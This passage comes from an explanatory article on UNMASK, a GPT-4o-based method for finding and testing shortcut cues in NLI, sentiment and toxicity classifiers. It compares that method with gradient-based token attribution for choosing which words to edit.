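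Other errors would exaggerate it. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and found that five had drifted from the original label, for example by weakening "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten changed the correct answer, a good model should lower its probability for the old label on those edits, which could account for several points of the average drop. The drops are also upper limits because many edits removed several patterns at once.

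The 15-point drop for overlap has an additional explanation. GPT-4o has to paraphrase heavily to keep a pair in the entailment class while leaving no more than two words in common, and a paraphrase is harder to recognise than a repeated phrase. Even a model that understood entailment fairly well might therefore lose some confidence. The paper has no control in which GPT-4o paraphrases as heavily but keeps the overlap. However, RoBERTa's near-zero result for "no" and "none" shows that rewriting doesn't automatically lower its confidence.

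### Why did the test miss film ratings?

UNMASK found no reliance in sentiment classifiers. None of the eight rules tested on IMDB or the five tested on SST-2 met the criteria, and the average changes were only 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST-2. This seems to conflict with the two earlier studies in which IMDB classifiers responded to ratings.

The rules resolve the conflict. The ten selected for IMDB all consist of opinion words, such as "superb", "crap" and "favorite", and none mentions a rating. The paper doesn't print the full list of candidates, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o never proposed a rating rule or later steps discarded one before the final test. The result therefore applies to eight lists of opinion words in one BERT model with one random seed, not to ratings such as "8/10". Even with a suitable rule, UNMASK would only have removed the rating, which is a weaker test than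 replacing it.

Ravuru and Srivastava expected the null result because sentiment words are central to the task. In terms of Eisenstein's example, the rules had picked out "amazing", not "pizza". But this doesn't explain why removing the words had so little effect. Insults such as "idiot" are just as central to the task in their toxicity dataset, and removing them lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 67 points, the largest effect of any rule. A more likely reason is that the edits had to preserve the sentiment. A 230-word review still contains plenty of other evidence after GPT-4o rephrases "superb", whereas an insult may be most of what makes a short comment toxic. UNMASK can thus confirm that a model relies on a pattern even when that pattern isn't an artifact.

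### What token scores can still add

UNMASK finds and tests cues without token scores, and a complete MultiNLI run cost less than $10 in language model fees. That weakens the case for using attribution to save effort, but the two methods get their suspected cues from different sources.

GPT-4o proposes patterns that look suspicious in the data, and its training data probably included discussions of negation and overlap in MultiNLI. Given the same pairs, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b proposed nine of GPT-4o's ten rules. This suggests that the method is repeatable, but not that it would find cues nobody has described. Token attribution starts from the trained classifier, so it can pick out a word that neither a person nor a language model would propose. It also doesn't require anyone to express the cue as a rule.

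Token scores can also help decide where to edit. Ross and colleagues used the gradient norm to choose which words to mask when they trained their editor. The smallest edits that flipped an IMDB prediction changed 17% of the text on average, compared with 26% when they masked random words instead. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh masked the top-scoring words in SST-2 sentences and had another model fill the gaps. They increased the share of masked words until the fine-tuned Gemma changed its prediction or half the words were masked.

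| Words chosen by | SST-2 | IMDB | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 33.4% | 31.0% | 42.6% |
| Gradient times input | 40.5% | 36.1% | 43.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7% | 43.3% | 43.8% |
| Random choice | 44.6% | 43.8% | 44.0% |

These averages are for one of their three editors, and the other two gave similar results. The gradient norm was clearly useful for sentiment but hardly better than chance on AG-News, which has four topics. Integrated gradients was no better than chance on any of the datasets, but it used only five steps and a zero baseline, both of which can make it unreliable.

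Nobody appears to have tested whether adding high-scoring words to UNMASK's candidates would reveal cues that it misses. Film ratings would be a good first test, because gradients and integrated gradients usually ranked them in the top five in the reviews that Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested. A developer could write a rule for those tokens, replace the ratings with contradictory ones, and measure how much the prediction changes.
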